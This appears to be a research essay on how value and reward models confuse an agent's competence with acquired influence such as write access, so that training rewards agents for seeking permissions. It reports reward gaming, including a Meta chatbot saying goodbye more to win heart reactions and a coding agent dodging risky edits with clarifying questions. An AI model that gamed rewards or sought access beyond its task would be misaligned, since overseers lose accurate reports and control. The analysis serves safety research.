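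Tien and colleagues improved the reaching policy by removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, and each removal helped by a similar amount. Removing inputs did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the task requires. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but raised success at reaching only from 4% to 10%. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse. Collecting new attempts and comparisons over 50 rounds of further training did not fix the problem either.

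Another test removed a cause of the reward from the reward model's inputs. The feeding policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received all the relevant information, but only 4% of the time when the inputs left out the food, because the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the spoon's position and on joint movements that had no bearing on the reward. A value model similarly overrates influence when its inputs leave out competence.

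The training data also resemble the pooled record of policies A and B. The share of random actions in an attempt measures incompetence and affects both the reward and how the arm moves. Another comparison on the reaching task used attempts from successive stages of a policy's training, much like successive versions of a deployed agent, and the results were no better. But the researchers did not test whether differences in skill had caused the link between speed and reward.

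The learned function also served directly as the reward, so the policy received full credit for the correlate. Joint speed could also rise far beyond its range in the data, whereas write access is either on or off. Broader kinds of influence, such as a budget or the number of permissions, could rise like joint speed.

Reward models for language models make similar mistakes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the features these models wrongly reward. It proposes separating these features, inside the reward model, from the ones that should determine the reward.

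Other repairs change the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two such methods. RRM adds examples that go against the spurious pattern, and CROME alters features that do matter and trains on the results. For access, the equivalent of RRM's examples would be episodes in which strong agents had little access and weak agents had a lot, but engineers have little reason to produce such episodes.

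### A hidden common cause in reinforcement learning

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where a hidden variable makes two features of a situation correlate. For example, people's daily routines make roads busy by day and quiet at night. A self-driving car can learn to associate darkness with little traffic, and then drive badly when a special event fills the roads at night.

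Ding and colleagues built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks with correlations of this kind. They trained policies with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested them after breaking the correlation. With SAC's reward in each original task set to 1, its reward in the changed tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.81. Methods designed to withstand random noise did worse than SAC on some tasks.

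To solve this, the researchers trained the policy on a mixture of real and artificial steps. They made each artificial step by replacing one feature of a recorded situation with its value from another record, chosen to differ greatly in that feature and little in the others. A learned model then predicted the reward and the next situation. With this training, rewards in the changed tasks ranged from 0.61 to 1.04, and performance on the original tasks stayed between 0.92 and 1.06.

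This solution might not work for competence and access. Suppose a trainer took an episode without write access and switched access on. The learned model would have to predict the new reward. If it had learned from the pooled record of A and B without information about competence, it would predict the same false gain of 24 points. In the setting that Ding and colleagues study, the hidden cause affects the situation but has no direct effect on the reward, whereas competence affects whether the work succeeds.

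Changing features directly can also help developers detect causal confusion before they deploy a policy. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) change one feature in an important situation and run the policy for a few steps. If it fails but a policy that ignores certain inputs succeeds, they conclude that the original policy relies on a spurious association.

One test of the method used a simulated taxi driver deliberately trained to infer a passenger's destination from a description of the passenger. The method flagged 4 of 16 important situations, all four at the point where the driver should drop the passenger off. It flagged none after the driver was retrained to use the destination there. Some steps still required manual inspection, and the method needs an environment where a developer can set features freely.

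### Habits learned from a single policy

Policy confounding comes from a policy's own regular behaviour, as with the agent in the corridor that stopped checking whether it had the key. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) defined the problem and demonstrated it in a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze.

At the start of the maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must then walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong goal and -0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, but a practised agent always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can ignore its memory. In the test version of the maze, ice makes the agent slide from one path to the other.

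To define policy confounding, let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent's network still uses. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy normally reaches. On the right side, every situation that shares this value of Φ(s) counts, including those the policy never visits. At the green goal, a practised agent always gets 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places an agent there, the reward can be 1 or −1.

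Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and two other small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. They compared PPO, which learns from the current policy's attempts, with DQN, which also learns from stored older experience. The PPO agents at first improved in both the original and changed worlds, but their performance in the changed worlds fell once they settled on one route. The DQN agents continued to do well in both.

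DQN's advantage depended on the size of its buffer. Agents with a 100,000-step buffer coped with the ice, but agents with a 10,000-step buffer got worse on it during training, because the buffer came to hold only experience from recent, very similar policies.

The researchers also checked whether the PPO agents had stopped using the signal. They changed the signal in an agent's memory and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect at the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, the effect had disappeared.

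Random actions reduced the problem in the maze. DQN agents with the small buffer coped with the ice if they continued to act at random 10% of the time, and PPO agents did so if the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. Random noise was not enough in the corridor with the key. Suau and colleagues designed these worlds as simple illustrations and did not study how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings.

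### When mixing policies helps and when it hurts

In the maze, narrow data caused the error, and adding experience from other policies prevented it. But mixing policies can cause the error when a value model has to distinguish competence from influence.

The difference is clearest when a second policy is added to each record. Suppose the maze record starts with a practised agent, both signals are equally common, and the second policy chooses its path at random. The coding record starts with policy A, and the second policy is B.

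| Share of episodes from the added policy | Maze: how much more likely a green signal is on one path than on the other | Coding: how much more often episodes with access succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 90 points | 11 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 24 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

The random policy weakens the link between path and signal because it ignores the signal when choosing a path. Adding B creates a link between access and success because B has more of both. Mixing policies therefore helps when the correlate varies independently of the true cause in the added data, and it can hurt when the two vary together.

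A larger buffer could thus make a value model trained on deployment outcomes worse. Older versions of a coding agent will often have been weaker, with less access, so keeping their episodes would strengthen the correlation between access and success.

The older policies in DQN's buffer were less competent too, but this didn't mislead the DQN agents. The agents could observe or remember everything that determined the reward, so a policy's skill had no hidden effect on what followed an action. Like ALOE's critic, DQN also avoids fitting the returns of older policies, because it estimates what will happen if the agent continues with its own best next action.

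Using only the newest version's data avoids the differences between versions but can leave policy confounding. Suppose the newest version asks for write access only after its tests pass. Access will then predict success because of the agent's habit, even if all tasks are equally difficult and access has no effect. A value model that ignored the test results could learn to rely on access instead.

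### Love reactions and goodbyes at Meta

Researchers at Meta observed a policy optimizing for a correlate in real use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the company's chatbot partly on "love reactions", the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart.

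Users often leave a heart when they close a chat, which is also when the chatbot is likely to say goodbye. The end of the conversation therefore causes both. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on P[Love]. They assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

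| Weight on P[Love] | Change in the rate of love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, most often when the user's message was unclear.

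The random assignment shows that training on P[Love] increased love reactions, but not that the goodbyes did. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, the increase in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have come from something else. Han and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's more cheerful tone contributed. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

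P[Love] had seemed reliable before the researchers trained on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in love reactions. None of those versions had been trained directly to get love reactions, so the researchers could not tell from this test which features a policy would exploit once it was.

The effect on behaviour also depended on how the researchers used the prediction. They used P[Love] as a reward, so the chatbot was rewarded for any response with a high predicted chance of a heart, even if no user would have left one. If they had used real hearts as the reward and the prediction only as a baseline, a goodbye would on average have been rewarded only for the hearts it caused.

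Lowering the weight to 0.1 avoided the repeated goodbyes, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for love reactions only where the helpfulness score is high, which they had not tried.

They did examine another difficulty with user feedback, which is that a heart may reflect the whole conversation as well as the latest response. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on these separate examples. It was only 3% less accurate than a model trained on the pairs. But the labels still came from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so, unlike with real hearts, the stage of the conversation could not affect whether an answer counted as good.

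In the Meta study, a deployment outcome and the chatbot's goodbyes had a common cause, and the policy produced more goodbyes. That cause was the stage of the conversation rather than competence, however, and the chatbot could say goodbye at any time. A coding agent needs an engineer's agreement to gain write access, which would limit its ability to gain more access in the same way if engineers often refused.

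The researchers had chosen love reactions partly because they were linked to continued use, which is closer to acquired influence. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The analysis controlled for some first-day activity, but people who like the chatbot for other reasons may both leave hearts and come back. Han and colleagues propose exploring signals such as retention and trust. Using them as rewards would directly reward a form of acquired influence.

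## Whether training on new outcomes removes the mistake

A value model learns to overrate access from records in which people mostly gave access to agents that did good work. If training then pushes agents to ask for access regardless of how well they work, more weak agents will have access and more episodes with access will fail. A value model retrained on those episodes should predict less success from access, and the incentive to ask would then fade even if no one found the mistake.

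*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with university admissions. Suppose a student's high-school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success at university, but only success in high school contributes to it. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones for the visit day. Cars will then predict success less well, and the university will reduce their weight. If the university gives weight to grades, students will study harder and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight.

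### What happens to the gap between A and B

Whether this works for policies A and B depends on how engineers respond when both ask for access more often. In the table, A still succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%, and access still has no effect on success.

| Share of episodes with access | Success with access | Success without access | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 20%, B 80% (original record) | 72% | 48% | 24 points |
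| A 80%, B 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| A 50%, B 95% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 22.6 points |
| A 100%, B 100% | 60% | No episodes | Unknown |

If A gains access as often as B, the gap disappears, because each policy supplies half of the episodes with access and half of those without. The self-correction argument describes this case.

In the third row, A has access two and a half times as often as before, but the gap has barely changed. B supplies 66% of the episodes with access and only 9% of those without. Access has become a weaker sign of a strong agent, but this is almost offset because working without access has become an even stronger sign of a weak one.

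In the last row, the retrained value model learns to predict 60% success with access, but the new data include no episodes without access. If it still predicts 48% for such episodes, a false gap of 12 points remains. That prediction could also drift in either direction as training changes the rest of the network, since no data constrain it.

Retraining therefore corrects the mistake only if influence varies for reasons unrelated to competence. A general rise in influence-seeking does not create such variation. In the linear model behind the slope formula, giving every agent the same extra influence raises the average and leaves the slope unchanged.

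The same condition applies to a single policy. Suppose the agent that is better at web tasks than at embedded code learns to ask for access on every task, and engineers now grant it in 95% of web tasks and 70% of embedded ones. The gap grows from 8 points to 8.7.

Nobody appears to have tested whether training on new outcomes corrects a value model that confuses access with competence. In Tien and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, however, new data did not correct the learned reward.

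### Gaming and improvement

Research on *strategic classification* studies what happens when people change their features in response to a rule that scores them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use causal graphs to separate two kinds of response. If Y is the quality that the rule tries to predict, the improvement caused by a rule f is

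I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming if it is not. Their example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will also improve. But if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their skill.

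By this definition, training an agent to seek write access encourages improvement if access helps its work, and gaming if competence explains the whole association. The theory assumes that people know the rule and decide whether each change is worth making. An agent in training does not need to know about the value model, because policy updates shift its behaviour towards what the value model scores higher.

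Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which. But a rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only a feature that has no effect on quality. In one example, X raises quality, quality raises Z, and the rule uses only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people will change both, and quality will rise.

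A confounded value model could do less harm if engineers grant write access only after a run of good work and an agent has no easier way to get it. Training that favours access will then also favour good work. The danger is greater where an agent can get access just by asking.

### When gaming reveals the cause

People's responses to a rule can also supply the causal information that Miller and colleagues show is necessary. In Bechavod and colleagues' model, a learner publishes the weight it gives each feature. Each person has a limited budget for changing their features and spends it on the one that raises their score most per unit spent. The learner then refits the weights to all the data so far and publishes them again. Bechavod and colleagues prove that if people change a feature often enough, its weight approaches its true effect.

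However, if nobody changes a feature, the learner may never learn whether it matters. In one of their examples, two features have true effects of 1 and 2 and are equally hard to change, and everyone starts with 0 on both. If the first published weights favour feature 1, everyone changes only that one. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which are 1 and 0. Nobody then has a reason to change feature 2, so every later round produces the same data and the same weights. The researchers avoid this by having the learner put a large weight on features nobody has changed yet.

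The theorem does not apply to competence and access, because two of its assumptions fail. The first is that the learner sees every feature that affects the outcome, apart from random noise, but competence is hidden. The second is that how much people change a feature depends on the published weights, their costs and their budgets, not on how good they were to begin with. But engineers agree to requests partly because an agent is competent, so even new access remains tied to competence, as in the third row of the table. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes this approach as indirect experimentation and notes that its results apply only to regression.

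### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies the more general case of any model whose predictions affect the data it later learns from, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the theory differs from strategic classification mainly in assuming that the data respond smoothly to the model, instead of modelling what each person wants.

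In this theory, retraining means fitting a model to the data the previous version produced, deploying it, and repeating. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that retraining converges to a single stable model if changes to the model change the data little enough, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

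A stable model can still be a bad one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that such a model appears optimal on the data it produces, although another model might do better on the data that it would produce itself.

A stable value model can also be wrong about causes. Suppose engineers respond to more requests by settling on granting access in 50% of A's episodes and 95% of B's. The retrained value model predicts a success rate 22.6 points higher with access, so the agents keep requesting it, and the next record looks the same as the last. No value model whose only input is access could predict these records better, so further retraining should leave it unchanged.

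The convergence results in *Performative Prediction* require the model to have little influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, removes this restriction for some kinds of feedback. In the simplest case, the average outcome in a situation x is

w·q(x) + k·m(x),

where m(x) is the model's current prediction, q(x) is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and w and k are the weights of the two. A model fitted to these outcomes by least squares will predict exactly this sum. If k is between 0 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final prediction by k.

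Hardt gives the example of a website where clicks depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. With retraining, the model still ends up predicting quality. With these weights, about a tenth of the initial error would remain after 22 rounds. If k is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge, but adding a large enough penalty on large predictions makes it converge to a multiple of q. The model then ranks situations correctly, although its predictions are on the wrong scale.

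This is less reassuring for a value model that sees access but not competence. Retraining removes the model's own influence on outcomes, but the model still learns whatever success rate goes with access for other reasons. If engineers always trust stronger agents more, the false gap is part of the stable signal that retraining converges to. Hardt's results also require every situation to remain in the data, so they don't cover the case where both agents always have access.

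Keeping old data slows the correction where it occurs. Hardt studies language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If each round's data are half real text and half text from the latest model, the error halves each round, leaving 0.1% of it after ten rounds. If developers keep all earlier data and add as much new data each round as the original pool contained, 34% of the error remains after ten rounds.

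The record of A and B behaves similarly. Suppose both policies have access in 80% of episodes after the original record, so the new data contain no gap. If the trainer adds 2,000 of these episodes to the original 2,000, the gap in the combined data is still 13 points. After nine such batches, it is 3 points.

### How often developers retrain

Most developers seldom retrain deployed agents on their own outcomes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents' weights change infrequently, if at all, after deployment. It attributes this to the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that a model forgets earlier skills, and the new safety tests each update requires. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar norm in reinforcement learning, where developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance declines. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online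 Experiential Learning for Language Models*, write that the experience models accumulate in deployment is "simply discarded". A frozen agent cannot learn from new outcomes to seek access, but it will keep any habit of doing so that it already has.

The exceptions vary in pace. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers of language models release a new model every few months. Composer's five-hour cycle is slower than Tab's, partly because the company tests each version for regressions before release.

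Meituan, a delivery company, updates a customer-service agent at least every few weeks. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists six versions that served customers between July 30 and October 15, each for about one to two weeks. The share of test conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% for the first version to 1.97% for the last. But the company did not use customers' ratings as reward. Most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier or to the food. Instead, an outside AI model looked for errors in the agent's conversations and helped construct corrections for training. So frequent updates do not always include training on the outcomes that developers ultimately care about.

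A system can also update its value estimates continuously. Behdin and colleagues describe one that Lyft deployed in 2021 to match drivers with riders, which updated its estimates from the results of its matches. Each match also moved a driver, which changed which matches were possible next. Lyft tested the new system by alternating it with the old one before using it everywhere.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

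Fast retraining corrects a mistake quickly only if the relevant outcomes also arrive quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer currently receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

If a developer rewards yearly contract renewals and updates the policy every five hours, it will make about 1,750 updates in the year before a given customer decides whether to renew. If it uses the value model's predictions in place of the renewal outcomes it doesn't have yet, each update can credit asking for access with the false gain of +0.19.

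By then, the policy may have changed the data needed for the correction. If each update raises the log-odds of asking for access by 0.01, an agent that starts by asking in 30% of tasks will ask in 98% after 500 updates, or about 104 days. If engineers always agree, few episodes without access will be left for comparison.

### Habits that cost nothing

Even training with a fully corrected value model discourages asking only in proportion to how much asking lowers reward. In the example, asking lowers reward by 0.05, whereas the uncorrected model estimated that it raised reward by 0.19. If policy updates are proportional to the estimated advantage, undoing the habit takes 0.19 / 0.05 = 3.8 times as many updates as creating it did.

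If asking lowers the true value by 0.01, the false gain is 0.23, and undoing the habit takes 23 times as many updates as forming it. If asking doesn't lower the true value, the corrected advantage is zero, so training on new outcomes doesn't discourage the habit. Another part of training, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the policy, might still remove it.

A habit can also survive training because the agent never tries the alternative. If an agent asks in every task, methods that learn only from its own actions have no evidence that not asking would have earned slightly more reward.

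This limit matters most to a developer who objects to unnecessary access in itself. Broad permissions increase the damage a later error could do, but unless the reward includes that risk, even a value model with no confounding will assign the same value with or without them.

### Outcomes that go missing

Influence can also affect which outcomes enter the record. Suppose A and B both have access in 80% of their episodes, so 60% of tasks succeed with or without access. If trusting engineers overlook half of the failures in episodes with access, and those failures go unrecorded, the recorded success rate with access is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%. Retraining had removed the original gap, but the missing failures create a new one of 15 points. Lenient scoring that counts failures as successes would have a similar effect.

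Training on users' edits can have the same problem. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that developers eventually left in place, and the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because users are responsible for the result, the method relies on them to correct flawed suggestions. If users came to trust the model and left its errors alone, the model would be trained to reproduce them.

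Composer is an example of how a policy can influence which of its actions receive a score. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. They argue that real use makes such problems easier to catch than simulated training does, because users who are trying to get work done will object. However, an engineer who has stopped checking an agent's work is less likely to object.

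## How to measure what influence itself adds to reward

Even a value model with no confounding would credit acquired influence if influence itself raised the recorded reward. Removing the bias from the slope formula leaves β, the reward that influence adds by itself, and training would keep pushing the agent toward influence in proportion to β. A developer therefore needs to know how large β is and where it comes from. If access helps the agent do better work, the reward is accurate, and the developer has to decide whether the better work justifies having an agent that pursues permissions. The developer should repair the reward if access only makes people score the work more generously.

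### Better work or more lenient scoring

Let q be the share of tasks that the agent does correctly, and ℓ the share of its bad work that engineers record as a success anyway. If engineers always accept good work, the recorded success rate is

q + (1 − q)ℓ.

Suppose write access raises q from 50% to 60%, and the trust that comes with it raises ℓ from 10% to 25%. Recorded success then rises 15 points, from 55% to 70%, although the work has improved by only 10. For leniency alone to produce the 24-point gap in the earlier example, trusting engineers would have to accept 46% of the bad work.

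Recorded rewards can't separate the two effects, because both raise the same number. The developer also needs people who don't know the agent's standing to measure q alone. Someone who knows that the agent has write access or a good reputation may be lenient for the same reason the engineer was. The judges should see a sample of finished work without learning which agent did it, what permissions the agent had, or whether the engineer accepted the work. Hidden tests can provide part of this measurement. So can rerunning a change to check whether it has the claimed effect, which Qi and colleagues did with merged fixes.

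Blind judges will still make mistakes, but mistakes unrelated to access can only shrink a real effect, not create a false one. If judges pass 10% of bad work and reject 10% of good work, a true improvement of 10 points will look like 8.

### Access granted at random

The most direct way to measure β is to assign write access to episodes by coin toss. If a vendor did this, policies A and B would each have access in about half of their episodes, and the success rate would be about 60% either way. Comparing recorded rewards with and without access gives the total effect of access, and having blind judges compare the work gives the part that comes from better work.

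Detecting a small effect takes many episodes. If about 60% of tasks succeed, the vendor needs roughly 1,500 episodes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point effect takes about 9,400 per group. The vendor needs even more episodes if it randomizes by engineer instead of by episode, which may be necessary because an engineer who sees the agent do well with access may score the agent's next task differently.

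Engineers will sometimes override the coin. Suppose heads raises the share of episodes with access from 30% to 80%, and raises success by 2 points. The coin changed access in half the episodes, so access raised success by 2 / 0.5 = 4 points in those episodes. This holds if the coin affects success only through access and no engineer does the opposite of what the coin assigns. A vendor could also randomize the default setting and leave engineers free to change it. Deng and colleagues call this a soft intervention, meaning a change that shifts a variable's probabilities without fixing its value.

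However, an engineer who knows that the agent got write access at random has no new reason to trust it and check its work less closely, so the experiment could miss most of the leniency. To measure the effect of trust, the vendor could randomize what engineers learn about the agent's past results. For safety reasons, a vendor will also probably hesitate to give a weak agent write access to important code, and an experiment on low-risk tasks measures the effect only for those tasks.

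### Just above and just below a threshold

If an organisation grants access to agents that score above a fixed cutoff on a trial, chance largely determines which agents near the cutoff get it. With a cutoff of 80, an agent that scores 81 gets access and one that scores 79 doesn't, even though the first may be no better. Comparing the later results of agents just above and just below the cutoff estimates the effect of access without having to assign it at random.

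Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design to test whether early success in science causes later success or only reveals talent. They studied a Dutch programme that had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers since 2000. Its committees rank applicants for an early-career grant and fund everyone above a cutoff. The table compares applicants within two ranks of the cutoff.

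| | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the ordering did not differ in their chances of winning a mid-career grant, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the jump. After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much grant money as the near-misses, a difference of about €180,000, excluding the early grant itself.

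An early grant is a form of acquired influence because it brings money and standing. Publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so the grant did not measurably improve the winners' research. Bol and colleagues think later committees probably responded to the award itself, which would resemble lenient scoring, but they can't rule out that the grant gave winners time to write better proposals. They also question whether funders should show evaluators an applicant's past awards.

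Part of the narrow winners' advantage came from applying more often. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the near-misses and 44% of the narrow winners won one. If the narrow winners who applied had won at the near-misses' rate, about 15% of all narrow winners would have won a grant, so more frequent applications might account for 5 of the 16 points. This figure is rough because the extra applicants may have been stronger or weaker than the rest. Trusted agents may similarly get more tasks. A vendor that rewards the number of tasks finished would then reward influence even if influence had no effect on success per task.

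The design fails if the score is too coarse. Suppose agents' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an agent must succeed at four of five trial tasks to gain access. Agents that just pass will succeed at 71% of later tasks and agents that just miss at 57%, even if access has no effect. With a trial of 100 tasks, agents with neighbouring scores would differ by only about one percentage point. The design also fails if engineers move agents they like above the cutoff. Even when it works, it measures the effect of access only for agents near the cutoff.

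### One policy with different access

A developer can also run one version of the agent twice on the same task, once with write access and once without, starting from identical copies of the code. Differences in version, task or setup then can't explain a consistent difference in success. But the test doesn't involve engineers who have come to trust the agent, so it measures how much the permissions help and doesn't measure the effects of trust.

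Ordinary records of a single version are less reliable, because that version may get more access on the kinds of work it does well, as the agent with uneven skills did.

Records from several policies allow another check. The within-policy slope compares episodes of the same policy that had different access, while the between-policy slope compares the policies' averages. For A and B, the within-policy slope is 0. Between the policies, B has access 60 points more often and succeeds 40 points more often, which gives a slope of 0.67. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two. Differences between A and B account for 36% of the variance in access, and 0.36 × 0.67 = 0.24. If access had the same effect everywhere and nothing else linked it to success, the two slopes would be equal, so a much steeper slope between policies suggests confounding. (V0's ranking loss uses a similar comparison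 within one policy.)

The same problem arises in people's work histories. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why women who have worked in the past are more likely to work now. Working may raise a woman's skills or change her circumstances, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or women may differ in lasting ways that affect both past and present work, which produces spurious state dependence.

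Heckman illustrates the difference with people who draw balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. If the urns differ from each other but their contents never change, people who drew red before are more likely to draw it again, even though drawing red has no effect on later draws. If each red draw adds red balls to the urn, it makes later red draws more likely. In another version, the contents change at random regardless of what the person draws, much as an agent's competence might change with each release.

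In a simplified form of the analysis, d(i, t) is 1 if woman i works in period t and 0 otherwise:

d(i, t) = φ(i) + δ · (earlier periods in which i worked) + U(i, t).

Here φ(i) is the woman's own intercept, δ is the real effect of past work, and U is chance. If researchers use one intercept for everyone, lasting differences between women move into the error term. Those differences also affected past work, so the estimate of δ is too high. A value model without information about competence has the same bias.

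In Heckman's data on married women, past work had an important effect on current work for women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for very general hidden differences between women. The effect was weak for younger women. Methods that controlled poorly for hidden differences "dramatically" overstated the effect of past work. A fixed intercept for each woman was also too simple, because the hidden differences tended to fade over time. A developer that updates an agent often would likewise need to model the agent's competence as varying between versions.

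Within-policy comparisons can also err in the other direction when records are short. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks with or without access. Each engineer tries the agent on two tasks and grants access for the second only if the agent succeeds at the first. Across the records that include access, the agent's success rate is 100% without access and 60% with it, so access appears to lower the success rate by 40 percentage points. Longer records reduce this error.

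Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, adjusts for the model in a similar way. Its developers wanted to separate the quality of an answer from its style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, predict each vote with a logistic regression in which the log-odds that answer 1 beats answer 2 are

(strength of model 1 − strength of model 2) + γ · (difference in style).

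They fit the strengths and γ together, so γ measures the effect of style with the models held fixed. For length, the style difference is the difference in the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Of the style features they tested, length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

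A developer could replace style with access in this regression and still estimate a strength for each policy. For A and B, the coefficient on access would be zero. But Li and colleagues warn that other hidden causes may remain. For example, a model's answers may be both longer and better on questions where it explains its reasoning. They planned randomized trials to address this. Arena gives a similar warning about a later version that adjusts for how positive an answer sounds. For a coding agent, the equivalent problem is a policy that has more access on the tasks it does well.

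### Editing the value model's input

A developer can test what a value model has learned about access by changing only the field that lists the agent's permissions in a recorded situation and measuring how much the prediction changes. For a value model fitted to the pooled record of A and B, with access as its only input, the prediction changes by 24 points. The test needs no new episodes, so the developer can repeat it after each update to the value model, before the new predictions affect the policy.

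The result shows how much credit the value model gives to access, but not whether that credit is correct. De Haan and colleagues avoided this problem in imitation learning by running the candidate policies and recording their rewards. A developer who edits only the value model's input needs to pair the test with another design, such as assigning access at random, in the same kinds of situation. The table shows how to read the combined results, in percentage points.

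| Change in prediction after editing access | Effect of random access on recorded success | Effect of random access under blind judging | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | All of the credit is false |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | Access improves the work |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | Access makes scoring more lenient |
| 24 | 10 | 4 | 14 points are false credit; leniency adds about 6 and better work about 4 |

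The edit can produce a misleading number if the rest of the input contradicts it. A transcript may show the agent changing the shared code while the edited field lists no write access, a combination that never appeared in training. The value model may also infer access from the transcript instead of the field, and then the test understates the credit. Both problems are smaller at the start of an episode, before the agent has used its access.

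### Separating skill from luck

Some training methods try to separate an action's effect from other causes when assigning credit. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers. Alice plays badly, but a strong teammate, Megan, wins the game for them. Ordinary training would make everything Alice did more likely. A normal baseline doesn't help much, because Alice didn't know how good Megan was and would have expected a 50% chance of winning.

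However, Megan's skill is known after the game. Mesnard and colleagues therefore use a hindsight baseline V(s, Φ), where Φ summarises information from the rest of the episode. When Φ includes Megan's skill, the baseline rises toward 1, and Alice's actions get almost no credit for the win.

This baseline leaves the average policy update unchanged only if Φ contains no information about the agent's action beyond what the situation gives. Otherwise the baseline can include the action's effect and subtract it from the advantage. In the extreme case, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. To prevent this, Mesnard and colleagues train a network to predict the action from Φ and add a penalty when Φ improves the prediction.

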